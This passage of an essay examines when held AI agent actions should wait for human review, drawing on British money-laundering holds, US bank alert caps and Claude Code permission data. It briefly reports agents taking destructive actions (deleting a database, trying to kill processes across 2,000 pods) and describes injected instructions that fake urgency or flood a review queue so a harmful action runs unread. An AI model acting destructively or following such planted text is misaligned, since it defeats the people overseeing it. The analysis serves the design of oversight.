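Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case in which holding an agent's action led to serious harm. Such harm is easy to overlook, because a break-in that follows a delayed password change looks like any other break-in. The better-known incidents involve actions that agents took or attempted, sometimes to fix or stop something. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a login problem, and Claude tried to kill processes across 2,000 pods, which would have disrupted training jobs. Actions that look like emergency repairs therefore still need some check.

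### A test for holding or acting

If an action runs at once, the expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. If the gate holds it, the reviewer prevents part of that loss, but the delay has a cost of its own. Holding therefore pays when:

chance of harm × size of harm × catch rate > delay cost

Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, which is $100 on average. A review is worth $13.60 at the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and $89 at auto mode's 89%. If the delay costs $10 an hour, waiting for a reviewer like those testers is worthwhile for only about 80 minutes. Waiting for auto mode would be worthwhile for more than eight hours, though its review normally takes seconds.

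The result is very different for the leaked password. Suppose revoking it has a 2% chance of breaking the checkout page, at a cost of $2,000, and a careful reviewer would catch 80% of those mistakes. The review would then save $32 on average. If a break-in would cost $20,000 and has a 5% chance of happening in the first hour, that hour of delay costs $1,000 on average, so the hold is worthwhile only if the reviewer answers within two minutes. The agent should revoke the password and tell someone afterwards.

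For the card dispute, the cost of delay depends on how often reviewers miss the deadline. If one request in ten is still undecided at 5 p.m. on Friday, holding the evidence for review costs $18 on average. That is more than the review is worth if it would prevent only $4 of expected harm, unless the shop moves requests with deadlines to the front of the queue.

Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, and the shop should add the resulting loss to the delay cost. If a reviewer refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $200, the average loss is about $4 per request. This reduces the value of a review from $13.60 to $9.60.

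The test uses averages, so it treats a 0.5% chance of losing $20,000 the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million. Both average $100, but only the larger loss would close the shop. The shop also can't reliably estimate the dollar value of harm that nobody can reverse or limit, such as publishing customers' home addresses. For those actions, it should require a person to decide, whatever the formula gives, and keep someone available to do so.

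The chance that acting will cause harm is usually a guess, and an attacker can exaggerate the harm of waiting. Hidden instructions in an email might tell the agent that a supplier must receive payment within ten minutes. If the gate released any action described as urgent, that claim would be enough to get the money out. The gate should rely on evidence of urgency that it can check independently, such as the card company's recorded deadline or the bill for a running job.

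### How Britain holds suspicious money

Britain has used a system of holds and approvals for suspicious money since 2003. A bank that moves money it suspects is criminal may itself commit a money laundering offence. It can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and request a defence for a specific transaction, such as paying a customer's mortgage. The bank must then wait, so the payment is much like a held action that the agency reviews.

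Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the agency has seven working days to refuse, starting on the first working day after the request. If the bank hears nothing, the law treats it as having consent. A refusal starts a further 31-day freeze, which gives investigators time to seek a court order over the money. If the freeze ends without one, the law treats the bank as having consent.

A bank that asks on a Monday and gets no answer can therefore pay on Thursday of the following week, assuming no bank holidays. If the agency refuses on the last possible day, the freeze ends more than five weeks after the request. A court can extend the freeze by months. *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, gives the limit as 186 days.

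The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) is guidance on requests for a defence against money laundering (DAMLs) and terrorist financing (DATFs). The agency has to answer a bank in time only if it refuses the request, so silence is a normal outcome. The guidance also stresses that a defence isn't permission to pay. The bank still has to decide whether to go ahead, and the money may still be criminal.

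The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* gives the number of money laundering requests and their outcomes (SARs are suspicious activity reports, the wider category):

| | Year to March 2023 | Year to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 74,431 | 57,081 |
| Refused | 1,995 (3%) | 2,881 (5%) |
| Expressly granted | 12,530 (17%) | 10,419 (18%) |
| Neither | 59,906 (80%) | 43,781 (77%) |
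| Money denied to suspected criminals | £272.7 million | £240.1 million |

The row for requests with neither answer comes from subtraction. It doesn't show exactly how many gained consent through silence, because it also includes requests that the agency closed as incomplete or that banks withdrew. But consent through silence was probably the most common result.

The agency reported an average decision time of 3.11 days in both years, but many customers must have waited longer. If all the unanswered requests in the second year ran for the full seven working days, they alone would raise the average wait across all requests above five days. The reported average may include cases in which staff decided early not to refuse but didn't tell the bank, so the customer kept waiting.

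Because silence counts as consent after the deadline, a reviewer who needs more time has to refuse, so some refusals seem to be requests for an extension. The agency later granted 906 requests it had first refused, compared with 72 the year before. It attributed the rise mostly to investigators using the 31-day freeze to continue their inquiries.

Requests barely changed the following year, at 57,666 according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The amount denied rose to £383 million, but The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* attributes more than £103 million of it to a single request. A few very large cases can therefore justify much of the system's burden, even if most holds achieve little.

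### What the holds cost customers

A freeze can stop someone paying rent or a company paying its staff. The National Crime Agency normally handles requests in date order and asks banks not to chase it for updates, but it will speed up a decision if a customer faces hardship, threatens self-harm or may lose a business. It is harder to jump the queue with a vague claim of urgency because a bank that reports a threat must pass on the exact words used, and one that warns of a company's collapse must list the payments at stake and show how the account was used before.

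If a bank has asked for a defence covering money in an account, it generally can't use that money to repay a defrauded card customer until the case is resolved or the agency accepts an amended request. A bank can ask for a standing exception for regular payments above the usual limit, but the agency has no deadline for answering.

The guidance also shows how to avoid leaving work half-finished. One of its sample requests covers a whole house sale, from exchanging contracts to paying off the mortgage and sending the seller the rest of the money. If the lawyer asked only about exchanging contracts, the agency could freeze the sale after the buyer and seller had committed to it.

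Customers have few quick remedies. *Money laundering*, an article on a Court of Appeal ruling, explained that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31-day freeze that follows a refusal. An earlier ruling, summarised in the New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007), gives customers some protection. It required the Serious Organised Crime Agency, the National Crime Agency's predecessor, to keep refusals under review and give consent once it had no good reason to withhold it.

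The annual report for 2023–24 counts refusals and money denied, but not the honest customers whose payments were delayed. The share of requests the agency didn't refuse doesn't show how many there were, since an unrefused payment may still involve criminal money. There seems to be no official estimate of how much these holds cost honest customers.

Still, the figures allow a rough hold-or-act test for small payments. Banks can operate an account without asking for a defence if the criminal property is worth less than a threshold. Britain raised that threshold from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023, and to £3,000 in July 2025. The security minister argued for the second increase in the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). In 2024, banks and other firms made about 23,000 requests for transactions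 between £1,000 and £3,000. The agency refused 182, or 0.8%, and these accounted for 0.1% of all the money denied that year.

The total denied was £240 million in one financial year and £383 million in the next, so 0.1% is roughly £240,000 to £380,000. Across 23,000 requests, the average hold was therefore worth between £10 and £17, before subtracting staff time at the bank and the agency. A week without access to £2,000 plausibly costs an honest customer more than £17, so raising the threshold looks reasonable by this test.

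The calculation leaves out any criminals the holds deterred and the risk that launderers will split large sums into payments below £3,000. The minister said the government had ways to detect this but wouldn't describe them. Banks must still report suspicious payments below the threshold, so investigators get the information even though the money moves.

### Delays that protect scam victims

The consent system can't help someone who is about to send honestly earned money to a scammer. According to the National Crime Agency, the money becomes criminal only when it reaches the scammer, so before then the bank has nothing to request a defence for. Since 30 October 2024, banks in Britain have had a separate power to delay these payments.

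Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the working day after the customer orders it. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that a bank can now take up to three days longer if, by that deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. A payment ordered on Monday could wait until Friday. The bank can use the extra time only to decide whether to pay, and must not wait longer than necessary. *FG24/6*, guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the same limit as four business days.

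The government explained in a policy note on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) that delaying a payment gives the bank time to contact the customer or someone else who can clear up the doubt. Contacting them is more useful than leaving the payment in a queue, because the customer may know something the bank doesn't. Still, some victims trust the scammer more than the bank and will insist on paying.

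The bank also bears some of the cost of a delay. *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024) provided for banks to notify customers of a delay and made the banks liable for any resulting charges or interest. That gives banks a reason to decide quickly, but interest on a house deposit is small compared with losing the house.

Suppose one in ten delayed payments is a scam, the average payment is £2,000, and a phone call stops half the scams. Each delay then prevents an average loss of £100, which is probably worth an extra day's wait for someone buying a sofa. A person due to complete a house purchase that afternoon could lose far more by waiting, so the bank should call them first.

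Nobody knows how accurate those assumptions are. There seem to be no official figures on how many payments banks have delayed under the power, how many were honest, or how much harm the delays caused. A fall in national fraud losses wouldn't show the effect of the delays either, because new rules on reimbursing scam victims took effect on 7 October 2024, only 23 days before the power to delay payments. To measure that effect, banks would need to record the length and outcome of every delay, then compare the payments they held with similar ones they didn't.

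### What should happen when nobody answers

Once a hold expires without a decision, the catch rate no longer matters, because nobody has looked at the action. If refusing and allowing are the only choices, the shop should compare the expected harm from running it unreviewed with the loss from never running it. There are often better choices, though:

| If nobody answers | When it works well | Example at the shop | Main weakness |
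|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A mistake would cost more than doing nothing | Email all 40,000 customers | Useful work doesn't happen |
| Allow | Harm is small and limited, but delay is costly | Send evidence in a card dispute | Harmful actions can run unread |
| Take an interim step | A cheap, reversible step stops most of the damage | Pause a runaway job | The interim step can do harm too |
| Call someone | Acting and waiting could both be very costly | Shut the checkout during an attack | Someone has to be awake and free |

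When a loss is growing, an interim step is often the best choice. If the job can save its state, pausing it stops the waste without destroying the work. If revoking the leaked password might bring down the checkout, the agent could instead allow logins only from the shop's own servers. The website would keep working, and a thief elsewhere couldn't use the password directly.

The shop should test these steps before giving agents permission to use them. A pause might make a job miss its deadline, just as freezing money preserves it for investigators but may leave an honest customer unable to pay rent. An interim step also needs a time limit and someone responsible for what happens next, because otherwise the shop still has an undecided action.

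Calling someone makes sense when the expected loss from waiting is far greater than the cost of interrupting them. The leaked password would have a 56% chance of causing a $20,000 break-in by 10 a.m., an expected loss of about $11,000. If waking an engineer costs $50, the call is worthwhile, though the agent should block outside logins first in case the engineer doesn't answer. Calls about every request would soon overload the engineer as well as the reviewer, so the shop should reserve them for losses above a set amount.

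When an action is held partway through a job, the expiry rule has to cover the whole job. The shop might have the agent return the $5,000 to the original account if the deposit fails, or complete the deposit if the withdrawal can't be reversed. Someone has to choose before the withdrawal runs, because refusing or waiting halfway through leaves the money in neither account.

The most serious objection to letting held actions run when their time limit expires is that a delay then has the same effect as approval. In the overloaded refund queue, where 36 requests arrive each hour and reviewers can decide 30, one action in six would run without anyone reading it. An attacker could deliberately make this worse by hiding instructions that lead an agent to file 60 trivial requests followed by a harmful one. Reviewers who took the oldest requests first would need two hours to reach the harmful one,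 and with a one-hour limit it would already have run.

Defenders can point out that the British system has treated silence as consent for more than twenty years, with safeguards. The National Crime Agency sorts requests by priority and risk during the notice period, so someone should normally have looked at a request at least briefly before it goes unanswered. The agency can gain another month by refusing a doubtful request. If it refuses a request involving suspected terrorist financing, later silence never counts as consent. The bank also remains responsible for deciding whether to pay.

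A shop could copy much of this. An automated check could screen every request on arrival and set any suspicious one to be refused if it expires. The shop could also cap the total loss it risks by allowing actions on expiry, and suspend that rule whenever the backlog suddenly grows. Those limits would stop the flooding attack from releasing a large payment, though it might still get some small ones through.

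The reply is persuasive for small, limited losses, but the British comparison is weaker for agents than for banks. A bank has to pay staff to prepare each request and risks prosecution if it moves criminal money without a defence, whereas an agent can file a thousand requests at almost no cost and faces no penalty. The shop should therefore let an action run when its hold expires only if it would accept the risk of running it with no review. Such an action may still be worth holding for an hour in case a reviewer is free to catch a mistake, even if it isn't worth holding until morning.

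## Do backlogs lead organisations to loosen their rules?

Letting held actions run when they expire is one way to relax a rule. A shop with too many refunds in its queue could also raise its limit from $50 to $100, so that the gate holds fewer refunds.

The pressure is mostly towards fewer holds, because people notice every time a hold interrupts them but rarely notice the harm it prevents. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a software release during which Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read some logs, although the developer had already approved that command several times in the same session. In the shop, the manager sees reviewers' wages on every payroll and hears from waiting customers, but a fraud that a reviewer stopped doesn't appear in the accounts.

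The manager may still have a good reason to raise the limit. Perhaps staff have investigated hundreds of refunds between $50 and $100 and found hardly any fraud, so the holds were achieving little. Or perhaps 336 refunds are left over every evening, and the manager raises the limit without knowing how many are fraudulent. The new rule is the same in both cases, and so is the relief, but only in the first case does the manager know roughly what it will cost. (Britain's higher threshold for small payments was closer to that case, since the government knew how little money the holds had stopped.)

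### What Claude Code users do with their settings

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. These seem to be shares of all users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about half did.

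Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 62% includes users who only told Claude Code to stop asking about one test command, which gives up far less oversight than turning off the checks.

The approval prompt makes it easy to loosen the rules. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, and the user can approve, approve and not be asked again, approve and switch to auto mode, or refuse. For a shell command, the choice not to be asked again also applies to later sessions. Users can change the rule while the prompt is interrupting them, when they want the prompts to stop and have little time to think about the change.

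These figures don't show why users loosened their settings. A developer who has seen the same test command run safely a hundred times has good evidence for allowing that command, but not for allowing every Python program the agent might write. The developer in *Stop asking me* had a similarly strong case for allowing Claude Code to read logs, but also favours broad shell access for experienced people doing development work.

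Some companies turned to auto mode because of this pressure. According to Anthropic, prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Both accounts come from articles that promote auto mode, though the settings data suggest that the problem was common. Auto mode is looser than careful manual approval but stricter than no checks, so whether Gusto relaxed its rules depends on how its engineers were actually handling prompts before.

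### How the defaults changed

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, while large companies had more time to review the change. It became the default on every plan in September, according to *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a guide by the software vendor Morph. Most of Anthropic's Claude apps began to follow in late October. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

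Besides its safety tests, Anthropic had a commercial reason for the change. Among its business customers, auto mode users completed about 25% more code changes, although the most productive developers may simply have adopted it sooner.

Users who had set a different default, including one with the checks off, kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, so the new default didn't automatically reach the least protected users. The change loosened the rules for people who had been approving actions one by one, but tightened them for people who gave up running without checks and for those with very broad standing rules, which auto mode suspends. Anthropic has also made the most permissive setting a little stricter. According to Morph, a few more actions have needed approval since mid-November even when the checks are off.

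GitHub has made a similar rule optional. When its Copilot coding agent changes code, the automated workflows that test the change don't run by default until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that a project's administrators could turn this approval off. GitHub's reason was that waiting slows feedback on the agent's work. It acknowledged the risks but gave no figures on how often approval had prevented harm, so administrators have little evidence to help them decide whether to turn it off.

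### U.S. Bank's alert limits

The best-documented case of organisations loosening their rules because they lacked staff comes from banking. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they use software that raises alerts for investigators to check. A bank with too many alerts can hire more people or review less, the same choice an organisation has when held agent actions pile up, although ignoring an alert doesn't release a held payment.

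U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country, set its number of alerts to fit its staffing, according to a U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts that its parent company accepted. One monitoring tool scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of investigating everything above a certain level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew.

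In internal memos, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to concentrate on a second set of searches, which were better at finding suspicious activity. That reason would have been sensible if the bank had not also capped the six busiest of those 22 searches. In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice) triggered alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers.

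Below-threshold testing gave the bank a good way to find out what it was missing. Investigators examine a sample of items just outside the alert limit, and if hardly any are suspicious, the limit is probably strict enough. By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items, and 17 of them led to a report to the government. An internal memo gave this as 26%, but it is 36%. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%. In the year to November 2011, the average rate ranged from 30% to 80% across the four searches that staff tested.

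Staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had only 32 investigators in 2012, and that April it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but the small analysis behind this claim had found that fewer than half did. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, concluded in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank ended the tests because they showed it was failing to address a continuing problem.

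A new compliance officer later ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. Staff replaced it with a fixed score, which they chose so that the tool would still produce about 500 alerts a month.

When the bank eventually reanalysed six months of transactions under better rules, it found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports covering $719 million. About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that the tests covered only items just outside the limits, where suspicious activity was probably most common.

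The penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined a former executive $450,000 for failing to act on warnings about the caps. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

### TD Bank's paused rules

A backlog can also stop an organisation from adding rules it needs. In a later case, TD Bank's American business had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the head of anti-money-laundering work responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, but neither admitted nor denied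 the rest of FinCEN's account.

TD's managers also approved changes to the list of high-risk countries that its software monitored only if those changes didn't increase the number of false alarms. Staff could remove a country that had become safer but couldn't add one that had become more dangerous.

Temporary exceptions lasted for years. In 2011, managers paused a rule that flagged large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. As a result, more than 150 alerts were never raised about one group of customers that claimed to trade in precious metals.

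From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's software left 92% of the bank's transaction volume unmonitored, and three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. TD's plea agreement included $1.8 billion in penalties. Backlogs explain only part of this failure. The bank had known since at least 2012 that it monitored almost no domestic electronic transfers, and FinCEN also blamed tight budgets and delayed software upgrades.

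Neither case can show how often a backlog leads a bank to loosen its rules. Regulators publish accounts like these when something has gone badly wrong, so banks that hired enough investigators don't appear in them.

### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and stopped proactively removing some kinds of content, but it gave a different reason. It said that it removed too many harmless posts and responded too slowly when it made mistakes. PPC Land reported Meta's estimate that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, may have been mistakes.

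EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many wrongful removals. Ben Leiner, a business lecturer at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2025) that Meta wanted to please the incoming Trump administration and save money on moderation. Both could be right, because a company can have good evidence of mistakes and still act mainly for political or financial reasons.

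Wrongful removals have since fallen. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a drop of half in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a drop there of more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content worldwide that quarter.

But mistaken removals would have fallen even if Meta had simply removed fewer posts. If a platform that removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, removed only a random half of them, it would make about 75 mistaken removals, although its judgement would be no better. To know whether the change was worthwhile, the platform also has to count the harmful posts it leaves up.

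Meta said that the prevalence of rule-breaking content stayed largely unchanged in most categories in the first quarter. The exceptions were violent content and bullying, which both increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. SMEX, another digital rights group, objects that Meta now measures prevalence against its looser rules.

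The looser rules could hide a real increase in views of violating posts. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views go to posts that break the old rules, and the new rules allow the posts that account for 40 of those views. The measured figure drops to 60, although people see the same posts. If weaker enforcement then adds 40 views of posts that break the new rules, the figure returns to 100, but it would be 140 under the old rules. Meta could find out whether this happened by having reviewers judge the same sample of posts under both sets of rules.

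### When a narrower rule protects more

The best defence of loosening is that a rule people ignore may protect them less than a narrower one they follow. Suppose a strict gate asks about every command, so many users turn it off and the others approve almost everything. A narrower gate asks only about some commands, which include half of the harmful ones:

| | Strict gate | Narrower gate |
|---|---|---|
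| Share of harmful commands it covers | 100% | 50% |
| Sessions that keep it on | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful commands users refuse when asked | 15% | 30% |
| Harmful commands stopped overall | 9% | 13.5% |

The narrower gate stops more harm here even though it covers only half of the harmful commands. With the same users, it would need to cover at least a third of all harmful commands to match the strict gate.

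These numbers are invented, but companies already use narrow rules that are hard to ignore. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a command outright still applies even when the user has turned off the other checks. At the healthcare technology company Garner Health, a manager uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve messages to other people.

The defence holds only if the narrower rule covers enough of the harm. U.S. Bank's own tests showed that its limits left out a great deal of suspicious activity, which weakens any argument that reviewing 500 alerts properly was better than skimming thousands.

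### Checks on a looser rule

The most direct check is to sample the actions the gate no longer holds. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit to $100, and the newly exempt refunds average $75. A review costs $1 and catches 80% of frauds, so it saves an average of $60 per fraudulent refund. Ignoring the cost of delay, holding these refunds is worthwhile if more than 1 in 60 (1.7%) is fraudulent.

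The shop could pay these refunds and then investigate a random sample of 200, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If it finds no fraud, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, which supports the higher limit. If it finds ten frauds, the rate is probably between 3% and 9%, and the shop should restore the old limit and find more reviewers. The sample should cover the whole range from $50 to $100, because refunds just above the old limit may not be typical. The shop should also repeat the exercise, since fraudsters may learn about the new limit.

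Detecting rare disasters takes a much larger sample. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 1,000 agent commands is harmful, a company would have to check about 3,000 and find no harmful ones. It could search more efficiently by running an automated reviewer, set not to block anything, on sessions with the checks off. People would then examine the commands the reviewer would have refused, plus a few of the others.

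A warning sign that is easier to check is a number of holds that follows staffing instead of risk. If the shop's agents propose twice as many refunds but the gate still holds 240 a day, someone may be adjusting the rules to fit what one reviewer can clear in a shift. Another sign is a series of rule changes that all reduce the workload, as at TD, because a company that followed the evidence would probably also find some actions it should start holding.

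The people responsible for clearing a backlog also shouldn't decide alone what goes into it. At U.S. Bank, one employee managed the monitoring software, ran the below-threshold tests, wrote the minutes that misstated why the tests ended, and prepared the software's validation reports. A regulator had already told the bank that the validation needed to be independent. Separating reviewers from rule-setters wouldn't have been enough, though, because some of the staff closest to the work wanted to investigate more, and the pressure not to came from the managers who controlled hiring.

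In the shop, the manager who pays the reviewers should therefore need agreement from whoever is responsible for fraud losses before raising the limit. That person may be too cautious if they never deal with the waiting customers, so they should see the effects of delay as well as the results of the sample. GitHub's option requires an administrator to make the change, which provides some separation in a large company but none in a project where the administrator is also the developer waiting for the tests.

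Exceptions should also end on a fixed date unless someone renews them. If a holiday rush overwhelms the reviewers, the shop might raise its limit to $100 for two weeks and check a sample of the extra refunds it pays. The software should then restore the $50 limit automatically, because people can miss a meeting scheduled to reconsider the exception. In 2020, TD's auditors found that half of the required reviews of its monitoring rules had been outstanding for three years. Anyone who wants to extend the exception should have to show the results of the sample.
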